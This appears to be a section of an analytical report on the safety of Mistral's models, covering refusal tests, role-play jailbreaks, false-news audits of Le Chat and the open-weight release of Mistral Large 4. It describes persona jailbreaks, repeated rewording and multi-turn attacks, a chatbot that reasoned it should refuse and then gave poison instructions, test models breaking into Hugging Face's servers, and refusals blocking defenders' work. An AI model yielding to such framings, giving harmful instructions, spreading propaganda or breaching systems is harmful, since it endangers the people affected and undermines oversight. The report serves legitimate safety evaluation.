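AILuminate's results cover models from 2024. The most useful evidence on newer ones is a small 2026 experiment by an independent researcher, who tested several Mistral models, from Ministral 3B to Medium 3.5. The test used 30 prompts from StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 forbidden requests. An automatic grader gave each answer a harm score between 0 and 1, and the researcher read a sample of the worst answers to check that they contained real instructions.

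Ministral 8B, a small model from December 2025, refused 23 of the 30 plain requests (77%) and had an average harm score of 0.17. The 3B and 14B versions did about as badly. Mistral Small 4 and Medium 3.5, both from spring 2026, refused between 93% and 97% and had average harm scores of 0.03 to 0.04. Five models from other developers, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, had similar results.

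Because the sample was only 30, the true refusal rate for Ministral 8B could lie anywhere between about 59% and 89%, but two other measurements suggest that the estimate is roughly right. Microsoft researchers using the same benchmark found that the model complied with 30.5% of plain requests. *AVID 2025 R0035* (Raj, 2025), an entry in a public database of AI flaws, reports harmful behaviour in 29% of adversarial test cases for a different model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small of January 2025.

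The improvement in spring 2026 is also plausible, because it appeared in both newer models, while all three older small ones did poorly. Mistral seems to have trained the newer models to refuse more. They are also much larger, which might have made them better at recognising harmful requests, but size alone doesn't explain the improvement well, since Large 3 is larger still and did badly on AIR-Bench.

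The improvement disappeared when the researcher asked the models to answer as a character from history or fiction. With this framing, every Mistral model scored between 0.45 and 0.51 for harm. The five other models averaged about 0.04, and none scored above 0.17 with any group of characters. Villains had the largest effect, but even heroes from children's books made the Mistral models more compliant. The researcher used one fixed wording and did not try to improve it.

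An increase from 0.04 to nearly 0.5 is too large to attribute to the small sample, especially as it occurred in every Mistral model tested. It is less certain that the weakness is specific to Mistral. In Enkrypt's later CBRN study, persona attacks succeeded 81.7% of the time across the ten models, compared with 38.2% for direct requests. Role-play evidently works against other developers' models too, and the five in the small experiment may have resisted only this particular wording. Four of those five also had no more than 14 billion parameters, so they are not a natural comparison for Medium 3.5.

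The experiment had begun with the question of which characters the models identify with. Ministral 8B chose the fictional murderer Hannibal Lecter about half the time. This turned out to have no special bearing on its safety, since the model was equally willing to play other characters.

The researcher also tried the role-play on Le Chat, where it usually worked after one or two attempts. The chatbot's slower "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, was somewhat harder to break. In one exchange about a poison, the model correctly identified the danger in its written reasoning and concluded that it must refuse, but then gave the instructions anyway. These were informal trials without a count of successes and failures, so they show only that the weakness was also present in a product that Mistral runs itself.

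### False news in Le Chat

Several testers have checked whether Mistral's products repeat false claims about the news. NewsGuard (2025) tested ten chatbots in August 2025, which repeated false claims 35% of the time on average. NewsGuard rates the reliability of news sites, and AI developers can use its data for guardrails, so like Enkrypt it has a commercial interest in the subject.

| Chatbot | Answers with false claims, August 2025 |
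|---|---|
| Claude | 10% |
| Gemini | 17% |
| Le Chat and Copilot | about 35% |
| ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot | 40% |
| Perplexity | 47% |
| Pi | 57% |

Le Chat scored close to the average and slightly better than ChatGPT, according to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) and TechBriefly (2025). The samples are again small. gentic.news gives Mistral's rate in a NewsGuard study as 36.67%, which would be 11 answers out of 30. Le Chat and ChatGPT would then differ by only one answer.

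By August 2025, the chatbots answered every prompt about the news. A year earlier, they had repeated false claims in only 18% of answers, but had declined to answer many other prompts. Some of the rise in false answers therefore comes from developers across the industry making their chatbots less cautious.

In April 2026, NewsGuard tested the free version of Le Chat on its own, using ten false claims about the war in Iran that came from or spread through outlets aligned with Russia, Iran or China. Blachez (2026) reports the results for three kinds of prompt in *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*.

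| Prompt | False answers in English | False answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question about the claim | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Question that assumes the claim is true | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Request to turn the claim into a post or news story | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All prompts | 15 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

NewsGuard's headline figure, that Le Chat repeats falsehoods half the time, gives equal weight to the three kinds of prompt. If 90 of every 100 users asked neutrally, eight assumed the claim was true and two wanted to spread it, the English rate would be about 15%. The neutral questions are the best guide to what an ordinary user will see, but there are only ten, too few for a reliable rate. The prompts in the last row test whether Le Chat will help a propagandist, and it mostly did.

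The test included no other chatbots, so it cannot show whether they would have done better on the same claims. It does show how some of the errors arise. When asked about a fictitious typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier, Le Chat cited a website from a pro-Russian network that seems designed to flood search engines and chatbots. The French armed forces ministry told NewsGuard that its version of Le Chat has no internet access. That prevents it from retrieving such websites, but doesn't make the underlying model better at rejecting false claims. Mistral did not respond to NewsGuard's requests for comment.

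In an earlier NewsGuard audit, in July 2025, which used false claims about France and President Macron, 58.3% of Le Chat's answers were false in English and 39.58% in French. In the April test, it did slightly worse in French. Neither language was consistently worse, and the overall rates depend on which claims are tested. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) includes Le Chat among 11 chatbots that repeated false claims more than 28% of the time on average in January.

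A government-funded test in Estonia provides the comparison that the April audit lacks. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives in three languages. The questions were neutral, biased or manipulative. Each answer received a score from 1 to 5, with 1 for repeating Russian talking points.

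Mistral's models, including Medium 3.5, finished in the bottom third. *European AI and the propaganda test* (Trabucchi) puts Mistral 47th of the 60, behind several Chinese models. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) says the institute judged all four Mistral models it tested likely to use Russian propaganda.

Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, and the institute had used a Claude model to score the answers. A model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, although disinformation experts had checked the scoring. This bias might explain Claude's lead, but it doesn't explain Mistral's rank well, since models from Nvidia and Alibaba did much better when scored by the same model. The models had no web access during the test, so unreliable search results were not the cause either. Some of Le Chat's trouble with propaganda therefore probably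 comes from the models themselves.

### Did Mistral choose to refuse less?

From 2023 until the end of 2025, Mistral's models without added safeguards refused fewer plain harmful requests than most rivals. This was the result for Mistral 7B in the tests by Röttger and colleagues, for two 2024 models in AILuminate, and for Large 3 in AIR-Bench. Because these tests used quite different prompts, their agreement is stronger evidence than any single result. The spring 2026 models had caught up in the only test available for them, the sample of 30 prompts. With disguised requests, both Enkrypt and the independent researcher found a wide gap between Mistral's models and the ones they chose for comparison. On false news, Mistral's models had an average score in one test and a poor one in another.

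Mistral could argue that it intended its models to refuse less. Mensch defended this approach in 2023, and the evidence from that period supports him. Adding the safety prompt made Mistral 7B refuse most unsafe questions, so the model could recognise them when instructed to. The two AILuminate runs show a similar policy of offering a permissive model and a filter for customers who want one.

A deliberate policy explains the later results much less well. A company that trains its models to refuse at least 93% of plainly worded harmful questions has no reason to want them to answer when a user invokes a wizard in the prompt. The chatbot that concluded it should refuse and then gave the instructions anyway was clearly not doing what its developer intended. Mistral also did not defend Pixtral's answers about children as a choice, and instead cited its zero-tolerance policy.

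Le Chat is also Mistral's own product, so Mistral is its deployer and cannot pass the responsibility to anyone else. Mistral built moderation into Le Chat, but the chatbot still wrote most of the false news stories that NewsGuard requested. A moderation model with no category for false information would not have stopped those stories.

The most likely explanation is that Mistral deliberately released permissive models, then taught newer ones to refuse harmful requests without enough practice on disguised ones. Outsiders also cannot rule out that StrongREJECT's public prompts, or similar ones, were in Mistral's training data. If they were, the newer models would refuse the prompts in their familiar form but not when they were reworded. The researcher found this pattern, but ordinary, shallow safety training could also produce it.

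Repeated tests could distinguish between these explanations. If Mistral's policy is for its models to refuse less, they should be permissive about some subjects, such as hacking, and strict about others, such as child abuse, regardless of how a user phrases the request. If the training is weak, refusals should depend mostly on the phrasing. If the models have learned particular prompts, they should do noticeably worse on hidden prompts of the same difficulty.

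Such a test needs the same prompts for every major release, both worded plainly and disguised in several ways, along with harmless requests to check whether a model refuses too much. It also needs more prompts than most tests so far have used. To tell a refusal rate of 93% from one of 97% with reasonable confidence, a tester would need about 460 prompts per model, around 15 times as many as the independent researcher used. The tester should run the prompts on each model with its default settings and again with Mistral's recommended safeguards, and publish the counts along with any ratios.

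MLCommons already has AILuminate's hidden prompts and has run Mistral's models with and without a filter. Running AILuminate again on Medium 3.5 would show whether the improvement on plain requests holds across thousands of prompts. Adding a version with assigned characters would show whether Mistral's output moderation catches the answers that the model's training doesn't prevent.

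## Mistral Large 4 and the release of cyber capabilities as open weights

Mistral advertised Large 4 for finding, reproducing and patching security flaws, and then let anyone download it. Finding and reproducing flaws are as useful to attackers as to defenders. Mistral took more care with this release than with its earlier ones, and it published how often the model refuses malicious requests. It has said much less about what the model could do for an attacker once someone removes those refusals.

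### From the preview to the open weights

Mistral opened a public preview of the model on 6 October 2026. Customers could reach it only through the company's API, so Mistral could watch their requests and adjust its safeguards. Meanwhile, cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities red-teamed the same model for Mistral with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Franzen reports that Mistral trained the new model for roughly two months on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. That training probably exceeded the AI Act's compute threshold.

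Mistral kept training the model during the preview using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets feedback and learns to favour what works. It released the weights of the improved version on 29 October, two days later than it had first planned.

This was a sensible way to release such a model. Testers who get fewer refusals see more of what the model can do, which is close to what Mistral's critics have asked for. Mistral could also have ended the hosted preview if something had gone wrong. A few weeks of early access let defenders look for flaws in their own software before attackers had the weights.

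But Mistral announced on the first day that it would release the weights by the end of the month. It did not say what test result would have stopped the release, so it is hard to know whether any finding could have changed the plan. The testers also started with an earlier version of the model than the one Mistral released. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41% in those three weeks, and Mistral reports large gains in cybersecurity too. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company repeated the red-teaming on the final version.

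Stanciuc notes that Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises. She reports only one piece of their feedback, which was about product features and not misuse. The testers wanted more control over the length of the model's reasoning, and Mistral responded by adding two shorter reasoning modes.

### What Large 4 can do

Most of Mistral's cyber results come from the Cyber Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent company that benchmarks AI models. One test in the index, CyberGym-E2E, uses real memory-safety bugs from open-source C and C++ programs. In such a bug, a program reads or writes memory it should not. The model has to find the bug, reproduce it by making the program fail, and write a patch.

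An attacker also needs the first two steps but then, instead of writing a patch, has to turn the failure into control over the program, which is often the hardest part. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can help a defender, but weaker evidence that it can carry out an attack.

The table gives the results for open models that Mistral AI and Stanciuc published at the release of the weights.

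| Model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 51% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% |
| Kimi K3 | 41% | not given |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% |

Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was now the best open-weight model "on cyber in particular and coding", but two Chinese models rank ahead of it on the Cyber Index in Mistral's own chart. At the preview, Mistral had limited the claim to models built outside China, which is easier to defend.

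Mistral also reported a score of 82% at the preview on what seems to be the same CyberGym test, so the result fell by three points while the company was reporting large improvements. The drop could be due to chance, a change in how Artificial Analysis ran the test, or the model refusing a few more tasks.

Refusals clearly affect scores on this test. Mistral says Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse to do the work. The large gap between GLM-5.3 and its Flash version may have a similar cause, though the charts don't include an explanation. The index therefore measures both skill and willingness, so a high rank does not show that Large 4 is more skilled than a closed model that refused.

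Large 4 scored well below the best closed models on other tests. Cornelißen reports that it scored 26 points on Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index, against 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 32 for the best open models in his comparison. On Terminal-Bench, it scored 41%, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. These tests don't measure hacking directly, but the results suggest that Mensch's comparison of his models with Mythos was too favorable to his own.

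Mistral's most open display of offensive cyber skill is its result on Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. Contestants typically break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The preview solved 93% of the exercises. *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that Mistral claimed strength in both offensive and defensive work. By the open release, the company's headline was "Trusted by Defenders".

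Outside opinion on these abilities is favourable so far. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) judged that Artificial Analysis's revised tests supported Mistral's cybersecurity claims, although they also showed weaknesses in programming. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, said the model detected vulnerabilities in source code about as well as other leading models. However, Booz Allen used a private benchmark, and Mistral published the statement in its own announcement.

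### The argument that refusals hinder defenders

Mistral gives two reasons for releasing these abilities as open weights: closed models refuse legitimate defensive work, and a supplier or a government can cut off access to them. Each reason rests on an event from the summer of 2026.

In July, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Nolan, Hugging Face's staff tried to use two Anthropic models, Opus and Fable, to respond. Safety guardrails in the Anthropic models blocked much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

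This is strong evidence that refusals can hurt defenders when they have the least time to work around them. The underlying problem is difficult to solve with better training alone. A penetration test, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems, can involve exactly the same commands as a real break-in. The difference is the owner's permission, which a model usually cannot check from the text of a request. A developer can make its model refuse both or help with both, or the developer can find out who is asking.

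Antipov (2026) reports in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак* that Mistral is preparing a separate variant of Large 4 for penetration testing, vulnerability analysis and imitating an adversary's behaviour. Only vetted corporate partners will get it, and they may test only their own systems or those whose owners have expressly agreed.

That is a good safeguard, but it fits poorly with the rest of the argument. If Mistral keeps the variant on its own servers, customers will depend on Mistral for their most sensitive work, much as they now depend on Anthropic. If it gives partners the weights, it has to trust every one of them not to leak them. The need for a special variant also suggests that the ordinary version still refuses some legitimate professional work, although Mistral says it does such work without unnecessary refusals.

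The second event was the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A bank that had built its monitoring around either model would have had to replace it at short notice. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Ortiz that new security workflows use a lot of computing on AI models, and that companies with open weights can build on them without fearing that a model will suddenly disappear.

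Lample is right about copies that a company has already downloaded, but a government could stop Mistral from publishing new versions. A company that uses a closed model every day could also protect itself against a suspension by keeping an open model in reserve, which would not need to be the best available.

Both events also help the case for Mistral's competitors. Three months before Large 4 existed, Hugging Face's team found an open model that would do the work. Stock answers that companies shouldn't trust Chinese models, because a developer could train one to leak a customer's secrets and future export controls might cover them. The second reason is weak, since his own point about public weights applies equally to Chinese weights.

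The first reason is better, though it applies to any developer whose training outsiders cannot inspect. Mistral says Large 4 has a "clear lineage from inception to release". A customer would find this claim more convincing if Mistral also described the training data and published its tests for hidden behaviour.

Mistral also argues that attackers increasingly jailbreak closed models while refusals hinder defenders. If so, the refusals of closed models do less good than their developers hope. But those developers can at least see jailbreak attempts and close the accounts. Mistral's refusals face the same jailbreaks, and no one monitors the model when it runs on an attacker's own machine.

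### The refusal rate of 96.6%

Mistral AI reports that Large 4 refuses, on average, 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public benchmarks. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT mostly contain written requests for harmful content or instructions. AgentHarm tests the model on harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, which is closer to how an attacker would use an AI agent.

| Model | Harmful cyber requests refused |
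|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4, preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

One encouraging result is that Large 4 did better than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both at refusing malicious requests and on the Cyber Index, so its refusals do not seem to have made it useless for defence. Large 4 will usually refuse a plain request for malware, which Mistral's older models were much less likely to do.

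Mistral's comparison omits DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the two open models that beat Large 4 on the Cyber Index. Mistral tested a different DeepSeek model instead. It also left out closed models, so the figures do not show how Large 4 compares with models from the companies whose refusals Mistral criticises.

The claim that 96.6% is the highest refusal rate among open models is also weaker than it looks. Mistral does not give the number of prompts. JailbreakBench has only ten on malware and hacking, and cybercrime is one of 11 categories among AgentHarm's 110 basic tasks. A tester would need roughly 750 prompts per model to distinguish a refusal rate of 94% from one of 97% with reasonable confidence, and Mistral almost certainly used far fewer. Chance could easily explain Mistral Large 4's lead over Kimi K3, but not its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

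An average can also obscure a poor result on one benchmark. If Mistral weighted the three benchmarks equally, Large 4 could have refused every request in two of them and still complied with about one in ten in the third. That would matter a great deal if the third were AgentHarm.

Mistral could have removed much of this uncertainty with a few more lines. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) states that xAI ran AgentHarm without adding any text designed to get around the model's refusals, and reports how the answers changed when xAI put its refusal policy in the system prompt. Mistral's chart gives neither detail. Its figure probably describes plain requests, because developers usually mention jailbreaks when they have tested against them.

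In *Hannibal Mistral*, the independent researcher's role-play experiment, Small 4 and Medium 3.5 refused about as many plain harmful requests as Large 4 does, but often gave harmful answers once they were in character. It is unclear whether Mistral has fixed this in Large 4, and the new refusal figure does not show whether it has. All three benchmarks are also public, so the model may have seen some of their prompts in training.

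Open models are also more vulnerable in long conversations. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open models, including Mistral Large 2. Attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as attacks in a single message.

An attacker without a clever technique can keep rewording a request. If each new wording had an independent 3.4% chance of getting an answer, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model may refuse one kind of request every time and another kind almost never. Still, a single-attempt refusal rate is a poor guide to how well the model resists someone who keeps trying.

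Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away. Large 4's size makes this more expensive than it would be with a small model, but one group could do it once and share the altered weights, since the licence permits modification and redistribution. Mistral has given no figure for how well the refusals withstand such training. The 96.6% figure is a useful if incomplete measure for the hosted API, but it applies to the open weights only until someone modifies them.

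### Mistral's own warning about attacks

Mistral acknowledged at the release that Large 4 might help people carry out real attacks. The company had noticed this since the preview, according to Antipov, but the model refused attempts against live targets while Mistral was monitoring requests. Mistral said it would keep strengthening the safeguards.

Mistral was right to say this publicly, and few of its earlier announcements were as frank. But the evidence from monitoring is limited. A competent criminal would be unlikely to choose a service whose operator was reading the requests, particularly when the weights were due in three weeks. Mistral could also count only the attacks it recognised, and a request to probe a server may look like an authorised test. It has not said how many attempts it saw or how it identified them.

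Mistral's timing is harder to defend. It saw a risk and planned further work on the safeguards, but released the weights before finishing that work. It may have judged, perhaps correctly, that other open models already posed much the same risk, but it does not appear to have published that comparison.

Large 4 comes with more safety information than the model cards for Large 3 and Small 4. At the end of October Mistral still owed the detailed technical report it had promised, which could fill some of the gaps. Apart from the refusal figures and the warning, it does not appear to have published:

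- the names of the red-team testers, what they found and what Mistral changed as a result
- the cyber scores of the version with reduced moderation, which would show more of what an attacker could get from the model
- a test of the weights after someone has trained the refusals away
- any tests of whether the model helps with CBRN weapons
- a risk report that weighs the evidence and explains the decision to release.

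The missing CBRN tests matter even though Mistral sells the model for coding and security, because a general model with a trillion parameters learns a great deal of chemistry and biology. Mistral may hold some of these documents privately. If Large 4 has systemic risk under the AI Act, Mistral must give the AI Office a model report that covers much of this list.

Mistral's licence gives it some control over firms that sell hosted access to Large 4. In its agreements with them, Mistral could require them to filter requests and report serious misuse. It had not publicly done so by the end of October. Such requirements would not cover attackers who run the model themselves, but they would cover the many people who have no access to the hardware. According to Stanciuc, even the compressed version needs four high-end Nvidia processors.

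### Finding out who gains more

Critics have had little time to examine Large 4, and no safety organisation seems to have published a detailed test of it. LeMagIT remarked that the release of the weights revealed little about the model's strengths and flaws. It also reported that Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company Orange, intends to test the model in depth. Those tests should show how useful Large 4 is to professional defenders, but probably not how much it would help attackers.

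How much Large 4 helps attackers depends on what they could have used otherwise. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro are also open, and both score higher on the Cyber Index. If they are also at least as good at attacks, Large 4 adds little danger, except perhaps by being cheaper or easier to adapt. This is the best argument for the release. But defenders could have downloaded the same two models, so they benefit less from the release too, and Large 4 is most valuable to those who cannot or will not use Chinese software.

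A direct test would compare the three models on offensive tasks after removing their refusals. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) already has a suitable method. AISI gives open and closed models 70 narrow cyber tasks, including exploiting vulnerabilities, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking into websites. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest require an expert. Each model gets five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

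Running all of these attempts on Large 4 would take up to 875 million tokens, which would cost less than $2,000 even at the higher of Mistral's two API prices, $2.10 per million. Staff time and removing the refusals would each cost far more, but a company of Mistral's size could afford both. If Large 4 solved no more tasks than the other two models, Mistral would have good evidence that attackers gained little, but the release would be much harder to justify if the model solved expert tasks that no open model had solved before.

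Tests on narrow tasks leave out the people using the model. Evaluators could give one group Large 4 and another the best earlier open model, then ask both to break into a practice network. A second trial could make the same comparison between groups of defenders finding and repairing flaws in real software. The difference between the groups in each trial would measure what Large 4 adds, which none of the scores above can do.

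Timing also affects whether attackers or defenders gain more. If an attacker and a defender both use Large 4 to find the same flaw on the same day, the attacker can strike as soon as an exploit works, while the defender has to write a patch, test it and wait for customers to install it. Early access for defenders partly offsets this delay, which is the strongest reason for a staged release. Three weeks is enough to fix many flaws in a company's own web application, but it may be far too short for software in hospital equipment or power stations.

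Mistral could say how many vulnerabilities its partners found during the preview and how many they had repaired by 29 October. Many repaired flaws in widely used software would be evidence that the head start worked. If the partners found many flaws but repaired few, Mistral would have had good reason to withhold the weights for longer.

After the release, investigators could look for Large 4 in attackers' tools, and maintainers of open-source software could record which model found each bug they fix. The bug records will be much more complete than the attack records, because people who report bugs usually want credit, while attackers hide their methods. A count of known attacks would therefore understate the harm, so the next release would still require tests of the model with its refusals removed.
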